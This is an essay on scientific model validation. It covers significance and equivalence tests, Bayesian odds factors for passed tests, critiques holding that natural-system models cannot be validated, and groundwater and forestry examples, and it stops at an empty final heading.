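# Validation as the gradual building of trust in a model through tests it survives

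## Models, tests and what it means not to reject a model

Model validation means checking a model against the part of the world it describes to judge whether people can rely on it. Engineers do it for simulations of aircraft, ecologists do it for models of ecosystems, and governments increasingly base policy on computer models that scientific agencies have examined first. People in these fields test a model and trust it a little more each time it does not fail, but few expect to prove it true. Whether they are right to do so, and how much a passed test should increase their trust, are questions for statistics and the philosophy of science.

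### The basic terms

A model is a set of assumptions used to make predictions about a real system. Many models run as computer programs, but a model can also be a single equation. The US National Research Council's *Model Validation and Prediction* (2012) gives a small example. Researchers have timed bowling balls, baseballs and basketballs falling from heights of up to 60 metres, and they want to know how long a softball would take to fall 100 metres. They have never dropped a softball, or anything else from that height, so they need a model to predict the time. Their model is an equation for a fall under gravity with air resistance.

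The equation contains two numbers that the researchers treat as uncertain: the acceleration due to gravity, which they place between 8 and 12 metres per second squared, and a friction coefficient between 0.2 and 2. Physicists know the strength of gravity far more precisely, but the council assumes a wide range to illustrate the method. Twelve timed drops narrow both ranges considerably. Adjusting a model's parameters in this way, so that its output fits known data, is called calibration.

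Verification means checking that a computer program correctly solves the equations of its model. A program can pass that check even if the equations wrongly leave out the effects of air. Validation means comparing the model with the real world. The usual engineering definition, from the American Institute of Aeronautics and Astronautics, is that validation is the process of determining how accurately a model represents the real world "from the perspective of the intended uses of the model". Sornette, Davis and colleagues (2007) reproduce this definition in *A General Strategy for Physics-Based Model Validation*. They also quote a shorter version by the engineer Patrick Roache, who describes verification as solving the equations right and validation as "solving the right equations".

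The engineering definition ties a model's degree of accuracy to a use, so it sets no universal pass mark. The council suggests that the researchers' rough model might be good enough even before calibration if they need the softball's drop time only to within two seconds. Someone who needs it to within tenths of a second has more work to do.

### From proof to confidence

Early writers on simulation hoped for more than a degree of confidence in a model. Lane (2015), in *Validity is a Matter of Confidence*, traces the idea of validity through operations research, the mathematical study of how organisations run. In an influential 1967 paper, Thomas Naylor and Joseph Finger took validating a model to mean proving it true, with its predictions as the final test. Van Horn (1971), in *Validation of Simulation Results*, instead described validation as "increasing to an acceptable level the confidence"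 that a conclusion about the simulated process also holds for the actual one. Van Horn added that there is no such thing as "the test". An experimenter chooses among many possible tests and weighs the cost of further testing against the consequences of being wrong. On this view, the acceptable level of confidence depends on the stakes, and a modeller can reasonably stop testing long before reaching certainty.

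The same idea took hold in system dynamics, a school of simulation that Jay Forrester founded for studying feedback in companies, cities and economies. In 1980, Forrester and Peter Senge published a list of tests for building confidence in such models. Balderstone reports in *Increasing User Confidence in System Dynamics Models* that they proposed seventeen tests: five of a model's structure, eight of its behaviour and four of its policy implications. In their account, validation begins when the model's builder gains confidence that the model behaves plausibly, and it then spreads to people who had no part in building it. Zagonel and Corbet, in *Levels of Confidence in System Dynamics Modeling*, quote a colleague's worry that many modellers find the list so daunting that they use none of it.

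Some tests on such a list carry more weight than others. Sterman (1983), in *Appropriate Summary Statistics for Evaluating the Historical Fit of System Dynamics Models*, called agreement with past data a necessary but weak test, since a determined modeller can fit any set of data as closely as desired. Rykiel (1996), in *Testing ecological models*, summarises a similar view from ecology, put forward by C. S. Holling in 1978, that confidence in a model's predictions grows with the number of tests it passes, though the next test might force its rejection. Rykiel prefers to separate this confidence from validity, calling a model valid if it meets a stated performance standard under stated conditions and using "credibility" for how far a user believes in it.

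### A significance test, step by step

These writers all describe growing confidence without using a formula. But statistics has a standard procedure for the individual test, and *Algorithm for Model Validation*, a shorter 2007 paper by Sornette, Davis and colleagues, starts from that procedure.

A crude model of one of the council's drops, a bowling ball falling from 60 metres, ignores the air. The drop time is then t = √(2h/g), where h is the height and g is the acceleration due to gravity. With g at 9.8 metres per second squared, this gives 3.50 seconds. In the council's example, measured times follow a bell curve centred on the true time with a standard deviation of 0.1 seconds, so about two thirds of them fall within 0.1 seconds of the true time.

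The tester begins by supposing that the model is correct. Statisticians call this supposition the null hypothesis, or H₀. If it holds, 95 timings in 100 should fall between about 3.30 and 3.70 seconds. Before looking at any data, the tester decides that a timing outside this range will count against the model. Even if the model is correct, measurement error will put a timing outside the range 5% of the time. This 5% is the significance level of the test. It is a convention, and a tester could choose a stricter or laxer level.

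Once the ball has dropped, the tester rejects the model if the watch shows 3.85 seconds but not if it shows 3.62. The test has no "accept" verdict. A reading of 3.62 fits a true drop time of 3.50 seconds, but it fits 3.55 or 3.70 just as well, so the tester has no reason to single out the model's value. Passing the test therefore means only that the result does not contradict the model at the chosen threshold.

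The tester may reject a correct model, at a rate set by the significance level, or fail to reject a wrong one. The chance of rejecting a wrong model is the power of the test, which depends on how wrong the model is and how good the data are. The chances for the bowling ball are as follows.

| Error in the model's predicted time | Chance of rejection, one drop | Chance of rejection, average of four drops |
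|---|---|---|
| None (correct model) | 5% | 5% |
| 0.05 seconds | 8% | 17% |
| 0.1 seconds | 17% | 52% |
| 0.2 seconds | 52% | 98% |
| 0.3 seconds | 85% | over 99% |

The row for 0.05 seconds roughly matches the delay that air resistance causes when a seven-kilogram bowling ball falls 60 metres, assuming a drag coefficient of 0.5. The airless model is known to be false, yet it still survives a single drop 92 times in 100, compared with 95 for a correct model. To have a nine-in-ten chance of rejecting the airless model, the tester would need to average about 42 drops.

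Someone who needs a bowling ball's drop time only to the nearest half-second can safely use the formula that ignores air resistance, and a test strict enough to reject the formula would not help them. The National Research Council therefore frames validation around a tolerance, so the tester asks whether the gap between prediction and reality is larger than the intended use allows.

Validation also reverses the usual incentives of a significance test. In a drug trial, an example used by Sornette and colleagues, the null hypothesis is that the new drug works no better than the old one, and the drug's developers hope to reject that hypothesis. Sterman describes the same hope among economists, who want to reject the hypothesis that some effect in their model is zero. Modellers who test their own model as the null hypothesis hope not to reject it. Small samples and noisy instruments make rejection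 harder, which hurts the drug developer's case but helps the modeller's, so nearly every model will pass if the testing is careless.

### One named rival, or all the rest

Researchers can test a model against one particular competitor or against all alternatives at once, and passing the test means something different in each case.

Suppose the competitor to the airless model is the same equation with air resistance, which predicts 3.55 seconds. Statisticians call the competitor the alternative hypothesis, H₁. Because it makes a definite prediction, the tester can calculate the power of the test exactly and see in advance that one drop will hardly separate the two models. But the test compares only those two. If the watch shows 3.90 seconds, a tester who must choose between them will prefer the model with air resistance, because it fits the reading better. Yet 3.90 is far from both predictions,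 three and a half standard deviations from even the closer one, and most likely something else has gone wrong, perhaps a mismeasured height or a late release.

Users of large simulations sometimes run two programs on the same problem and treat agreement between them as validation. Sornette and colleagues point out that comparing the programs with each other doesn't test either one against the real world. Even when researchers compare both with data, they learn only which one does better, not whether either can be trusted.

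The more relevant test for validation is therefore one whose alternative is what Sornette and colleagues call "all the rest", meaning every hypothesis that differs from the model. The bowling-ball test above was of this type, since a timing outside the range counts against the airless model whatever the reason. Such a test has no single power, because the chance of rejecting the model depends on which alternative is true. If the true time differs from the model's by half a second, the tester will almost certainly reject the model, but if it differs by a thousandth of a second, the tester will reject the model barely more often than if it were correct. After a pass, the tester can say at most that the data do not contradict the model, and they also do not contradict some of the alternatives, including many close to the model.

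### Growing trust without acceptance

Sornette and colleagues argue that trust in a model builds up gradually. They are replying to critics who hold that nobody can validate a model of a natural system. They say statisticians have long known that no one can prove a hypothesis true. The only way to develop increasing trust in a model, they argue, is by "subjecting it to more and more tests" that "do not reject it".

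In the paragraph just before, on tests against all the rest, the same writers remark: "Multiplying the tests will not help in accepting H₀."

The two statements seem to conflict. If more tests do not help anyone to accept a model, it is hard to see why they should lead anyone to trust it. One possible answer is that acceptance is a verdict while trust is a matter of degree, so trust can grow even if the model is never accepted. Sornette and colleagues probably have this in mind, since they want to replace the single verdict with a continuing process and propose a formula that raises or lowers trust after each test. The distinction removes the contradiction, but it does not explain where the increase in trust comes from. A tester who passes the airless model after one drop has observed a result that would occur 95% of the time if the model were correct and 92% of the time given the air that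 is actually there. This is very weak evidence for the model, and it is not obvious that ten or a hundred such results would amount to much more.

Running more tests also makes it more likely that a correct model will be rejected. A correct model that faces twenty independent tests, each at the 5% level, will fail at least one of them with probability 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. We should therefore not expect even a correct model to pass every test in a long series, and a modeller whose model does so may have been lucky, or may have chosen tests that hardly any model would fail. Passing tests never justifies accepting a model, and it is hard to say what a series of tests needs, besides many passes, to justify trusting the model more.

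## Why passed tests cannot prove a model true

Sornette and colleagues set out to answer Oreskes, Shrader-Frechette and Belitz (1994), who had argued in the *Science* paper *Verification, validation, and confirmation of numerical models in the earth sciences* that nobody can verify or validate a numerical model of a natural system. At the time, US agencies were using computer models to judge whether a proposed repository at Yucca Mountain, Nevada, could safely hold nuclear waste. The Department of Energy defined validation as determining that a model "indeed reflects the behavior of the real world". Oreskes and colleagues thought that no test could establish this, and that the word "validated" would lead officials and the public to mistake predictions for facts.

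### The author who stays home when it rains

Oreskes and colleagues use "verify" in its everyday sense of showing that something is true, not in the engineer's sense of checking a program. In their example, an author promises to spend the next day at home revising a paper if it rains. A visitor finds the author at home working on the paper and concludes that it is raining. But the sun may be shining, and the author may have decided the paper was worth staying in for.

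Logicians call it affirming the consequent when someone knows that A leads to B, observes B, and infers A. A modeller makes this mistake by reasoning that a correct model of an aquifer would predict the water level in a well, that their model did predict it, and that their model is therefore correct.

The logic is sound, but it applies to far more than computer models. Oreskes and colleagues accept that it rules out verifying a scientific hypothesis "of any kind", and they cite Ptolemy's astronomy, which agreed well with observations for centuries before the Copernican revolution overturned it. So the fallacy is no special reason to distrust models of aquifers or climates. A weaker inference can also still hold. If the author usually goes out on dry days, finding the author at home is some evidence of rain.

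### Systems that are never closed

In another version of the story, it rains but the visitor finds the house empty and decides that the author's statement was false. The visitor then learns that the author had to leave because of a death in the family. The statement was incomplete because it didn't allow for emergencies. Oreskes and colleagues argue that we can prove a statement true only in a closed system, where nothing outside the statement can interfere. Such systems exist in mathematics and formal logic but not in nature.

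Groundwater models have gaps in their data for practical reasons. A modeller needs to know how easily water moves through the rock across a whole region but can measure this only in some places. The measurements usually describe much smaller volumes than the blocks of rock in the model, which may be metres or kilometres across. Drilling enough holes to fill the gaps could change how the water flows.

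This premise weakens failed tests as well as passed ones, since in the story a failed test misled the visitor. Modellers can only derive a prediction from a model with the help of auxiliary hypotheses, extra assumptions about things like inputs and instruments, and any of these may be at fault when the prediction fails. Konikow and Bredehoeft (1992), in *Ground-water models cannot be validated*, had argued that modellers can test and invalidate a groundwater model but never validate it. If natural systems are as open as Oreskes and colleagues believe, invalidating a model is not straightforward either. They reply in a note that it is at least possible in principle to disprove a model, though not to prove one. They concede that in practice a modeller whose prediction fails knows that something is wrong but may be unable to find out what.

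Some parts of a model are much less doubtful than others. *On the (im)possible validation of hydrogeological models* (Andréassian, 2023) describes a reply to Konikow and Bredehoeft by the hydrogeologist Ghislain de Marsily and colleagues. De Marsily's group pointed out that groundwater models rest on the conservation of mass, which nobody seriously expects to fail, and on Darcy's law, a well-tested rule relating the flow of water through rock to differences in water level. They placed the real uncertainty in the parameters and the geometry of the rock. Tests against data not used for calibration could increase confidence in those.

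### Different models with the same output

Konikow and Bredehoeft also argued that calibrating a model does not produce a unique solution, and illustrated this with models of the Dakota Aquifer in South Dakota, salt beds in New Mexico and the Coachella Valley in California. Philosophers call the general problem underdetermination. When the data fit more than one model, we cannot determine from the data which is right.

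Under Darcy's law, for example, the flow through each metre of an aquifer's width equals the slope of the water level multiplied by the aquifer's transmissivity, a measure of how readily its full thickness carries water. If the water level in a row of wells falls by 2 metres per kilometre, a model with a transmissivity of 500 square metres per day implies a flow of 1 cubic metre per day through each metre of width. A model with a transmissivity of 1,000 implies 2 cubic metres. Both models reproduce the water levels exactly, and measuring the levels in a hundred more wells would not help anyone choose between them.

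The models do predict different effects from pumping. If someone pumps water from a new well at a steady rate, the model with the higher transmissivity predicts about half as large a fall in the surrounding water level. A pumping test could therefore distinguish between them. Oreskes and colleagues say that scientists can choose between models that are equivalent on the evidence only on other grounds, such as simplicity or personal preference. This is true of the evidence already in hand, but scientists can often collect more, as one of their own examples shows. Similarities between the animals of Africa and South America once seemed to support continental drift and lost land bridges equally well, but geologists later found other evidence that the continents had moved. Such evidence can eliminate a known rival, although it can't exclude every model that nobody has thought of.

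### Errors that cancel

A model can also make a correct prediction because its errors offset one another. In 1965, modellers forecast how far groundwater levels in the Blue River Basin, a heavily irrigated part of Nebraska, would fall by 1982. *Sustainability of Ground-Water Resources*, by the US Geological Survey (USGS), reports that the forecast and measured declines were roughly similar. But irrigation had used far more water than the modellers assumed. With the true amount, the model would have predicted much larger declines than occurred, apparently because it underestimated both the water that the aquifer releases from storage and the water that wells draw from elsewhere, such as streams. The errors did not cancel completely, since the model overestimated the declines even with too little pumping, according to *Groundwater model of the Blue River basin, Nebraska* (1986).

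Errors that cancel under test conditions may not cancel elsewhere. Suppose a tester uses the formula for a falling ball that ignores air resistance, and wrongly believes that gravity accelerates the ball at 9.5 metres per second squared instead of 9.8. For a bowling ball falling 60 metres, the formula gives the correct time, 3.55 seconds, because the weaker gravity makes up for the missing air resistance. For a softball with a drag coefficient of 0.5 falling 100 metres, the formula gives 4.6 seconds, but the true time is about 5.4 seconds. Air slows a light ball much more than a heavy one, so the error in gravity no longer makes up for ignoring it.

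Modellers sometimes choose equations that offset the errors a computer introduces when it divides continuous time and space into steps, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computer Simulations in Science* (2013). The philosopher Eric Winsberg uses such cases to argue that verification and validation are hard to separate, because the equations work only in combination with the method of solving them.

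Cancelling errors are mainly a problem when nobody knows about them, and Oreskes and colleagues say there is often no way to detect them. That seems right if the tester looks only at the model's final output. The Blue River auditors found the problem by checking the pumping separately, but by then the forecast period was over.

### Good fits to the past

Even a model that fits all existing data may predict the future badly. Konikow (1986), in *Predictive accuracy of a ground-water model*, examined a model of two river basins in central Arizona that another hydrologist had calibrated on data from 1923 to 1964. In 77 wells, the predicted declines in groundwater levels over the next ten years exceeded the observed ones by an average of 73 feet (22 metres), and the predictions correlated poorly with the observed changes.

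Oreskes and colleagues cite a review of five such audits in which no model had predicted the future accurately. They say the models usually failed because the modellers had misunderstood the system or had not foreseen a change in it. In *The conceptualization model problem*, Bredehoeft later estimated, from limited evidence, that new data overturn the basic picture behind a groundwater model in 20–30% of analyses.

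This part of the case rests more on experience than on logic, and the audits could have turned out differently. Five audits are also a small sample. In Arizona, a large error in the assumed pumping could account for the average overestimate, so much of the fault lies in an input, the modellers' forecast of human behaviour. But Konikow found that the pumping error could not explain the pattern of errors across the wells, and suspected other faults, such as treating a three-dimensional aquifer as two-dimensional. The source of the error hardly matters to a water manager who relied on the prediction. The audits are a good reason to expect less of groundwater models, but they don't show that the models can never deserve trust.

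### Certainty or confidence

These premises rule out certainty, but Oreskes and colleagues do not think they rule out growing confidence. "Confirmation is a matter of degree", they write, and the more numerous and varied the successful observations, the more probable it is that the idea behind the model is sound. Bredehoeft, Neuzil and Milly (1983) had reasoned in much the same way a decade earlier in *Regional flow in the Dakota aquifer*. They used their account of the aquifer's flow to simulate the movement of sulfate, found reasonable agreement with the actual distribution, and concluded that this "increases confidence" in the account.

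The two sides may therefore seem to disagree only about a word. A 1991 report from Sandia National Laboratories on models of nuclear waste sites stated that nobody can ever validate a model, and that validation is therefore "a process of building confidence in models". Oreskes and colleagues called the statement "almost incomprehensible", although it is close to their own view of confirmation. They objected to keeping the name "validation" for a process that cannot produce a validated model. Bredehoeft and Konikow (1993), in *Ground-water models*, likewise argued that the public takes "valid" to mean "correct", whatever caveats scientists attach. In *Office of Ground Water Technical Memorandum No. 93.04* (1993), the USGS told its staff to adopt more neutral terms such as "model testing" and "history matching", but added that the choice of term "will not affect the level of confidence that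 is justified".

Rykiel doubted that new words would help and preferred to educate the audience. Dictionaries list "confirm" and "validate" as synonyms, and ecologists keep technical terms such as "succession" even though the public uses them differently.

Oreskes and colleagues also conclude that models are mainly of heuristic value, meaning that they are useful for guiding further study. This doesn't follow from the lack of certainty, since people reasonably rely on many things they cannot prove. A better argument for it is that underdetermination and cancelling errors can let a wrong model pass a test. Where they are likely, a pass should raise confidence only a little, and repeating the same kind of test may add almost nothing, as with the hundred extra wells. Passed tests can still build trust, but it is doubtful how much a typical one adds.

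Regulators can worsen this problem by starting from a convenient assumption. An official assessment of Yucca Mountain concluded that the site was "not disqualified". Oreskes and colleagues note that this makes safety the null hypothesis and leaves critics to prove that the site is dangerous. A weak test would then favour the site, as it favours a modeller who hopes the model will pass.

### Coarse predictions

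Sornette and colleagues reply that the impossibility of proof is "hardly news" to statisticians. That is a fair point about statistics, but the Department of Energy's definition suggests that the impossibility was still worth pointing out to the people who commissioned models.

In their other reply, Sornette and colleagues suggest that validation is possible to some degree if we ask only for approximate answers at a suitable scale. For many complex systems, the only way to find out exactly what will happen is to let the system run. Physicists nonetheless developed the laws of heat and fluids by ignoring most of the detail about individual molecules. Sornette and colleagues also cite work by Navot Israeli and Nigel Goldenfeld on cellular automata, grids of cells that change according to simple rules. Some of these grids have no shortcut for predicting every cell, yet Israeli and Goldenfeld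 could predict them at a coarser scale.

This reply answers the objection that a model omits fine detail better than it explains the groundwater failures. The Arizona model was wrong by an average of 73 feet across 77 wells, and that average is already a coarse quantity. The Blue River forecast did get the rough size of the declines right while missing much of their pattern, as the reply would lead us to expect, but the size was right partly because errors offset each other. A less detailed prediction is easier to get right, but a tester still needs a reason to think the model will get it right again.

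### Acceptable for a use

Another response is to stop asking whether a model is true. Rykiel argues that modellers can validate a model as acceptable for a use if they state its purpose, the criteria it must meet and the context in which it applies. As a possible convention for ecology, Rykiel proposed that a model's most important outputs should fall within the 95% confidence interval 75% of the time. A model that meets its criteria may still misdescribe the underlying causes. Rykiel thinks tests can validate a model's performance but not its theoretical content.

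Stating a model's context partly answers the problem of open systems. A model of the vegetation on Mount Saint Helens might assume that the volcano does not erupt. An eruption would not refute the model, but it would put the mountain outside the conditions for which modellers had validated the model. They can extend those conditions by testing the model on new cases, which Rykiel calls qualification. If it fails a new test, they can still use it where it has already passed.

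Oreskes and colleagues had anticipated this reply. The Sandia engineers wanted models that were adequate for showing compliance with federal regulations, but Oreskes and colleagues asked whether the regulations themselves were adequate and who decides what level of accuracy is acceptable. These worries are reasonable, because a lenient standard makes validation easy. But they concern the choice of standard, which people can debate openly and separately from whether a model meets it.

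Parker (2020) argues in *Model Evaluation* that even confirming a model, as Oreskes and colleagues recommend, is usually the wrong goal. Most models contain deliberate simplifications, so scientists know from the start that they are false. If scientists say that a good fit to data "confirms the model", users may trust it for purposes that its simplifications make it unsuitable for. Parker instead proposes testing the hypothesis that the model is adequate for a particular purpose, which can be true even when the model is false.

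Parker distinguishes two kinds of adequacy. A model is adequate in a single instance if using it on that occasion achieves the purpose. It is adequate for a type of use if particular users, following a particular method in particular circumstances, are very likely to achieve the purpose with it. For example, forecasters might want a model that reliably predicts whether a hurricane will raise the sea above a dangerous level within 48 hours.

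Adequacy in one instance is often easy to establish afterwards. If a model is supposed to predict tomorrow's output from a wind farm to within a stated error, its users need only wait a day. Adequacy for a type of use is harder to establish because it covers cases that nobody has yet observed. Testers can check a sample of forecasts, and a large random sample gives good support. The logical gap that Oreskes and colleagues identified remains, because the model might have done well on that sample by chance. But adequacy is a much weaker claim than truth, and ordinary statistics can measure how well the sample supports it.

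### Beyond the tested range

Sampling doesn't help when testers can't observe the conditions in which a model is meant to be used. Parker gives the example of a model that predicts how radioactive material would spread from a damaged reactor. Testing it directly would mean waiting for an accident. Scientists can compare its predictions with the spread of other materials in other places, but if those places are flat and the reactor stands among hills, good results give only weak support. Climate projections are even harder to test directly, because scientists make them for several possible futures, of which at most one will happen.

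Parker also describes a model of the Rhine delta that researchers built to compare water policies up to the end of the century. They checked whether it correctly indicated when past lake levels had crossed damaging thresholds, and whether experts found its response to changes in the dikes plausible. After these and other checks, they judged the model adequate, but Parker notes that they did not explain why the checks were enough.

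The philosopher Joel Katzav has argued that for climate models the difficulty is serious enough that we should give up judging adequacy and ask only whether their results are real possibilities. Parker replies that identifying real possibilities is itself a purpose for which a model can be adequate, and an easier one than predicting climate to within a stated error. This seems right, but it helps only those who can use the weaker result. An engineer deciding how high to build a dike may need to know how likely a flood is, not just that it could happen.

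For the softball, the formula with two cancelling errors is wrong by about 0.8 seconds, which is too much for anyone who needs a precise drop time. Dropping bowling balls from 60 metres would not reveal this, however often the formula passed. To judge whether the formula will work for the softball, the tester has to know something about air resistance. More generally, the case for relying on a model beyond its tested range depends on some belief about how the real system works. We still have to ask whether the model is right about whatever matters in the new conditions, even if we don't ask whether all of it is true.

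Andréassian recommends judging a model's power to predict separately from its power to explain. This is sensible within the tested range, where a model may predict well for the wrong reasons. Outside that range, its predictions are only as credible as the explanation behind them, unless someone can test the model in conditions more like those of its intended use. The hydrologist Vit Klemeš proposed such tests in 1986. The easiest uses one period for calibration and another for testing. Harder versions calibrate a model on wet years and test it on dry ones, or transfer it to a neighbouring river basin, and the hardest does both. Klemeš later wrote to Andréassian that he had always expected modellers, especially those with a product to sell, to avoid the tests because they knew their models would fail.

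## When a passed test counts as evidence for a model

Passing a test is good evidence for a model if modellers avoid that test because they expect their models to fail it, but very weak evidence if nearly every model passes. To quantify the strength of this evidence, a tester needs to know how often an acceptable model would pass and how often an unacceptable one would.

### The odds factor

Suppose a tester considers only two possibilities, and thinks them equally likely: the model is acceptable, or it is wrong by a stated amount that would matter to its users. The odds that the model is acceptable are then 1 to 1. If the model passes a test, the tester can update these odds using Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities in the light of evidence. The tester multiplies the earlier odds by the chance that an acceptable model would pass, and divides by the chance that the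 wrong one would.

A correct model fails with a probability equal to the significance level, and a wrong one fails with a probability equal to the power of the test. The number by which a pass multiplies the odds, called its odds factor, is therefore:

odds factor = (1 − significance level) / (1 − power)

At a significance level of 5% and a power of 80%, passing the test multiplies the odds that a model is correct by 0.95/0.20, or 4.75. Out of 1,000 correct models and 1,000 wrong ones, 950 correct models would pass, but only 200 wrong ones. If the power is only 10%, 900 wrong models would pass, and the odds factor falls to 0.95/0.90, or about 1.06.

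When tests are independent, their factors multiply. Starting from even odds, three passes on the strong test raise the odds to about 107 to 1, or a probability of about 99%, while three passes on the weak test raise the probability only to about 54%. A model would need about 29 passes on the weak test to match one pass on the strong test, and even a correct model has less than a one-in-four chance of passing all 29.

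The odds factor explains how trust in a model can grow as Sornette and colleagues describe, without anyone ever accepting the model, and why it may grow very slowly. When the airless model of the falling bowling ball passes a test on one drop, its odds against the version with air resistance rise by a factor of only 1.03. Passing separate tests on 42 drops would raise them by a factor of about 3.7. But a single test on the average of the same 42 timings has a power of 90%, so passing it would raise the odds by a factor of 9.5. Splitting the data into many small tests loses much of the evidence, because the tester keeps only a verdict from each drop and discards the timing.

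*Rejection Odds and Rejection Ratios* (Bayarri, Benjamin and colleagues, 2015) does the matching calculation for failed tests by dividing the power by the significance level. This gives 16 for the strong test and 2 for the weak one. A failure divides the model's odds by this number, so one failure on the weak test cancels about thirteen passes on that test.

Some checks cannot detect the errors that matter. Pernas-Álvarez and Crespo-Pereira (2026), in *Agentic discrete-event simulation for manufacturing system design*, had AI agents build simulations of machines and production lines from written descriptions. One agent built valid models in 93 of 108 attempts. The other 15 models ran normally but gave wrong answers, and only comparison with reference models caught all of them. Seeing that a program runs therefore doesn't change the odds that it has an error of this kind (an odds factor of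 1).

### How the amount of data changes the verdict

Suppose a model predicts that some quantity is 100, and its users can tolerate small errors but not an error of 5. Single measurements scatter around the true value with a standard deviation of 10, so the average of n measurements has a standard deviation of 10/√n. At the 5% level, the tester rejects the model if the average is more than 1.96 × 10/√n away from 100.

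| Number of measurements | Largest gap from 100 that passes | Chance of rejecting a model wrong by 1 | Chance of rejecting a model wrong by 5 | Odds factor of a pass (correct against wrong by 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 9.8 | 5% | 17% | 1.14 |
| 32 | 3.5 | 9% | 81% | 4.9 |
| 400 | 0.98 | 52% | over 99.9% | over a million |

With four measurements, a model with an unacceptable error of 5 passes 83% of the time. With 400 measurements, it almost never passes, but a model with a harmless error of 1 also fails about half the time. A failure is then only weak evidence about whether the model is usable, because it just halves the odds that the model's error is 1 rather than 5.

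Ordinary tests therefore tend to pass bad models when data are scarce and reject good ones when data are plentiful. The null hypothesis is that the true value is exactly 100, and hardly any model is exactly right, so with enough data a tester can reject almost all of them. Robinson, Duursma and Marshall (2005), in *A regression-based equivalence test for model validation*, point out that this is the reverse of what we would want. A larger sample should make it easier to show that a useful model is useful.

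Data are scarce in forestry because weighing a tree usually means cutting it down. Foresters estimate the weight of standing trees with equations fitted to felled trees, and they need to know whether an existing equation works for a new species or site. Paul, Radtke and colleagues (2018), in *Validation of allometric biomass models*, studied this using 12 pairs of large data sets. With samples of 15 trees or fewer, testers would accept an unsuitable equation 37–46% of the time. At a 5% significance level, a pass would then multiply the odds that the equation is suitable by only about 2 to 2.6. They recommend sampling at least 50 trees of each species.

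The two kinds of mistake also affect different people. In *Use of the Interval Statistical Procedure for Simulation Model Validation*, Sargent, Goldsman and Yaacoub (2015) define the model builder's risk as the chance of rejecting a valid model, and the model user's risk as the chance of accepting an invalid one. With four measurements of the quantity predicted to be 100, the builder's risk is 5% for a correct model and the user's risk is 83% for a model wrong by 5. Sargent and colleagues think the user's risk is especially important and must be kept small, but they say people validating models rarely set both risks in advance.

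### What a verdict leaves out

The odds factor of 4.9 for 32 measurements is right for someone who knows only that the model passed. Someone who also knows the measured average can calculate a more informative factor. If the average was 100.5, the data are about 24 times as probable under a true value of 100 as under a true value of 105. If it was 103.4, the model still passes, but the data are about four times as probable under 105, so the result is evidence against the model.

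Bayarri and colleagues make the same point about rejections. A rejection at the 5% level with 80% power multiplies the odds against the null hypothesis by 16, if we know only that the test rejected it. But they calculate that a result that only just reaches the 5% threshold favours the alternative by at most about 2.5 to 1 under reasonable assumptions. A modeller who reports only "passed" or "failed" therefore leaves out useful evidence.

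The odds factor also depends on the size of error the tester has in mind. With 32 measurements, the test has a power of 40% against an error of 3, so a pass has a factor of about 1.6. Against an error of 10, the factor is in the thousands. The same pass is strong evidence that the model is not wrong by 10 but weak evidence that it is not wrong by 3. It makes little sense to ask how strong the evidence from a pass is without saying which errors the pass is supposed to rule out. The philosopher Deborah Mayo develops this idea under the name "severity".

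### Making "unacceptable" the null hypothesis

Robinson and Froese (2004), in *Model validation using equivalence tests*, proposed reversing the hypotheses, so that the tester assumes the model is unacceptable and passes it only if the data provide strong enough evidence against that assumption. Statisticians had developed equivalence tests for clinical trials, to show that a cheaper treatment works about as well as an established one.

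The tester first chooses a margin, the smallest error that would make the model unacceptable, which is 5 in the example. The tester then tests two hypotheses, each at the 5% level: that the true value is at least 5 above the prediction, and that it is at least 5 below. The model passes only if the tester rejects both. This is the same as requiring the 90% confidence interval for the error to lie between −5 and 5. The interval is 90% rather than 95% because each test leaves 5% on its own side.

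With 32 measurements, the confidence interval extends 1.645 × 1.77, or about 2.9, on each side of the observed error, so the model passes only if the observed error is below about 2.1. With only four measurements, the interval extends 8.2 on each side, so no model can pass, however accurate. A pass is possible only with at least 11 measurements. With 400, the observed error can be as large as 4.2, and a model with a harmless error of 1 passes almost every time.

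A pass on this test is also better evidence. With 32 measurements, a correct model passes about 76% of the time and a model that is wrong by 5 passes 5% of the time, so the odds factor is about 15, compared with 4.9 for the ordinary test. The drawback is that about one correct model in four fails for lack of data. The tester needs about 55 measurements to give a model with an error of 1 a 90% chance of passing. But more data now make a good model more likely to pass, and a modeller can no longer raise the chance of a pass by collecting less.

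Adding a margin is not enough if the null hypothesis is still that the model is acceptable. If a tester with 32 measurements rejected a model only when its error was significantly greater than 5 at the 5% level, any model with an observed error below 7.9 would pass. A model that was wrong by 5 would pass 95% of the time.

Sargent and colleagues keep "acceptable" as the null hypothesis but avoid this result by considering the user's risk before setting the threshold. Their example is a queue in which customers spend 11.8 minutes on average. The model has the correct average service time but assumes too little variation in service times, so it predicts only 10 minutes. The tolerance is one minute either way. They set the threshold so that a model exactly one minute out would pass 40% of the time, which required an observed difference below about 0.9 minutes. The difference was nearly 1.8 minutes,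 so the model failed. An equivalence test at the 5% level would have required a difference below about 0.4 minutes. The two procedures differ mainly in how much risk they leave with the user.

### Equivalence tests in use

Robinson and Froese demonstrated their method on a forest growth model and a large database of field measurements. Robinson, Duursma and Marshall then extended it from averages to individual predictions. This matters because a model can be right on average while predicting too much growth for some trees and too little for others.

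Equivalence tests can validate one aspect of a model and not another. In *A validation and evaluation of the Prognosis individual-tree basal area increment model*, Froese and Robinson (2007) tested a growth model that foresters use in the north-western United States against independent survey data. Under the criteria Froese and Robinson had chosen, the tests did not validate the model as a predictive tool, but they usually validated its structure as a theory. The model overpredicted diameter growth by 14% but volume growth by only 2%, so how much the failure matters probably depends on which of these a forester needs.

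The reversal can change how many results count as successfully replicated. A large cancer biology project repeated experiments that included 15 results originally reported as showing no effect. It counted a repetition as successful if neither the original study nor the new one found a statistically significant effect, and 11 of the 15 succeeded. Pawel, Heyard and colleagues (2023), in *Replication of "null results"*, object that researchers can almost always meet this standard by making the new study small enough. When they applied equivalence tests with a generous margin of 0.74 standard deviations, only 4 of the 15 pairs passed, and the other 11 were inconclusive. They also calculated Bayes factors, which show how much the measurements themselves, rather than the test's verdict, shift the odds between two hypotheses. Only one pair had Bayes factors above 3 in favour of no effect in both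 studies.

Ordinary tests are still used for validation. *Subtrace-Conditional Validation of Simulation Models and Digital Twins* (2026) proposes testing a simulation many times, each time using recorded data for some of its inputs and simulating the rest. It calls passing all of these tests a "stronger certificate that the model is valid" than passing one test with every input simulated. The extra tests can catch errors that a single test would miss. But to keep false alarms rare across the whole set, the tester must make each test harder to fail, which lowers its power. With 32 measurements and an error of 5, splitting the 5% significance level among seven tests would reduce the power of each from 81% to about 55%. Whether the certificate is stronger therefore depends on the power of the whole set, not just the number of tests.

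### Choosing the margin

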